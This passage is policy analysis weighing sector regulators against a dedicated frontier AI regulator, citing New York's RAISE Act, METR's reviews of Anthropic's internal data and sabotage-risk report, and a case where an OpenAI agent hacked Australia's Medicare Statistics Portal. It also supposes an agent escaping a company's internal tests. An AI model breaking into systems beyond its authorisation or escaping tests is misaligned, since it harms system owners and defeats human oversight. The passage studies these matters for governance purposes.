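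The new office does not yet have much expertise of its own. On 21 September, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, Spangler reported the office's first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for developers in November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". For now the Act mainly requires developers to publish and report, so the office will learn about a model largely from what its developer writes.

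The federal government could still override the RAISE Act. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy that would limit state laws, and Hochul signed the Act days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warns that the order could lead to federal opposition. But an executive order cannot override a state law without an Act of Congress or a court ruling, and New York was still preparing to enforce the Act in mid-November 2026. The Act also lets the new office approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

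| | Powers over the developer | Access to unreleased models | Technical staff | Can act before release | Crosses sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Only if it sells financial services or the Treasury designates it | No | For finance | No | No |
| MHRA | Only for products meant for medical use | Only for medical devices | For medical devices | Yes, for medical devices | No |
| AI Security Institute | No | If the company agrees | Yes | No | Yes |
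| New York's new office | Yes | Reports, apparently not models | Very few | No | Yes |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to meeting all five requirements on paper, but it has few staff, and it is unclear how far its powers apply before release.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website for data on Australia's public health insurance, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

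No sector regulator seems to have been able to prevent this. The breach involved health data, but Australia's medicines regulator oversees drugs and medical devices, not statistics websites. The privacy commissioner could investigate if the files contained personal information, but might well begin with the victim, the agency that ran the portal. The police could investigate a computer crime, but such offences usually require a person who intended to break in. These bodies could act only after the breach, and none appears to have had the authority to test the agent beforehand or to make OpenAI report what it had done.

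OpenAI instead decided for itself what to offer. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October and set out new internal measures, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

A law like New York's might not have helped much either. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than the months OpenAI took, but it applies only to "critical safety incidents". If New York defines these as California does, a break-in that hurt nobody would rarely count. Australia's government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts to describe the delays. Faster reporting by developers helps only if officials act on the reports.

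The sector model works better for the portal itself. Someone was responsible for its security, and a regulator that required public bodies to test their websites might have found the weakness first. Fixing it would have stopped human hackers as well as OpenAI's agent.

### METR and Anthropic's internal data

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined evidence from inside Anthropic in 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. At that pace, the models would improve as much on such tasks during the twenty months that Ofcom's latest package will probably take as they previously did in about forty.

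Anthropic let METR see the data, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. If so, that is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, though no such regulator had asked for it.

Two earlier reviews show how much METR depends on the company's terms. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and let it comment on what the public version left out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks from automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about using the models, which had a small sample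 and questions that METR thought too coarse. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

Anthropic deserves credit for inviting these reviews, and METR for publishing unwelcome findings. But METR could not have begun without Anthropic's consent, and it could not make Anthropic rewrite its report. Voluntary review also tends to miss the companies that most need it, because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

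No sector regulator could have taken METR's place, because the speed of research inside a laboratory falls outside medicine, finance and communications. A securities regulator could act if a company misled investors about that speed, but its purpose would be to protect their money. The FCA could ask how faster progress might affect banks, but could not demand the research data behind the estimate. Better training for regulators could not close the sector model's gap on this risk.

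### The best reply for the sector model

Defenders of the sector model can object that these two cases and the list of requirements favour their opponents. Both cases concern the developer's own conduct, and a medicines regulator will look inadequate against a list of what it takes to oversee developers. Most people harmed by AI will be harmed in a particular setting, such as a loan application or a hospital ward. A frontier regulator could test a model for months without learning that tired nurses accept its summaries without reading them, whereas a health regulator might already know.

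Existing regulators can also respond to new models without waiting for new laws. New York's financial regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model can require them to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. This approach works whoever built the model, and so does securing the systems that attackers might target. In two British pilot schemes, officials used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 government departments.

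Regulators that lack technical staff could share them. Suppose ten regulators each want to know what a new model can do in their field, and a specialist needs four months to draw out the model's abilities and another month to apply the results to one industry. Working separately, the regulators would need 50 months of specialist time. They would need 14 if one team did the first part for everyone. Britain already has such a team, the AI Security Institute.

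A shared team is a strong answer to the problem of expertise, because regulators would not each need their own frontier laboratory. It does not solve the problem of access, because the team could test only the models that developers agreed to show it. If it found a serious danger, the FCA could restrict banks' use of the model and the MHRA could restrict its use in devices, but neither could stop the developer from releasing it to everyone else. The team also could not help with an agent that escaped from a company's internal tests unless the company reported the escape.

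Parliament could fill part of the gap by giving the AI Security Institute, or a regulator working with it, a legal right to see unreleased models and incident records, and leaving most rules about use to the sector regulators. That would keep much of the sector model while accepting much of the argument for a frontier law. Supporters of the two approaches would then disagree mainly about whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

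The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants that power to exist. It also thinks several approaches may be needed together, including targeted rules for known risks and a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would be as broad as any in the Online Safety Act, so Parliament would again have to decide who should work out what it requires.
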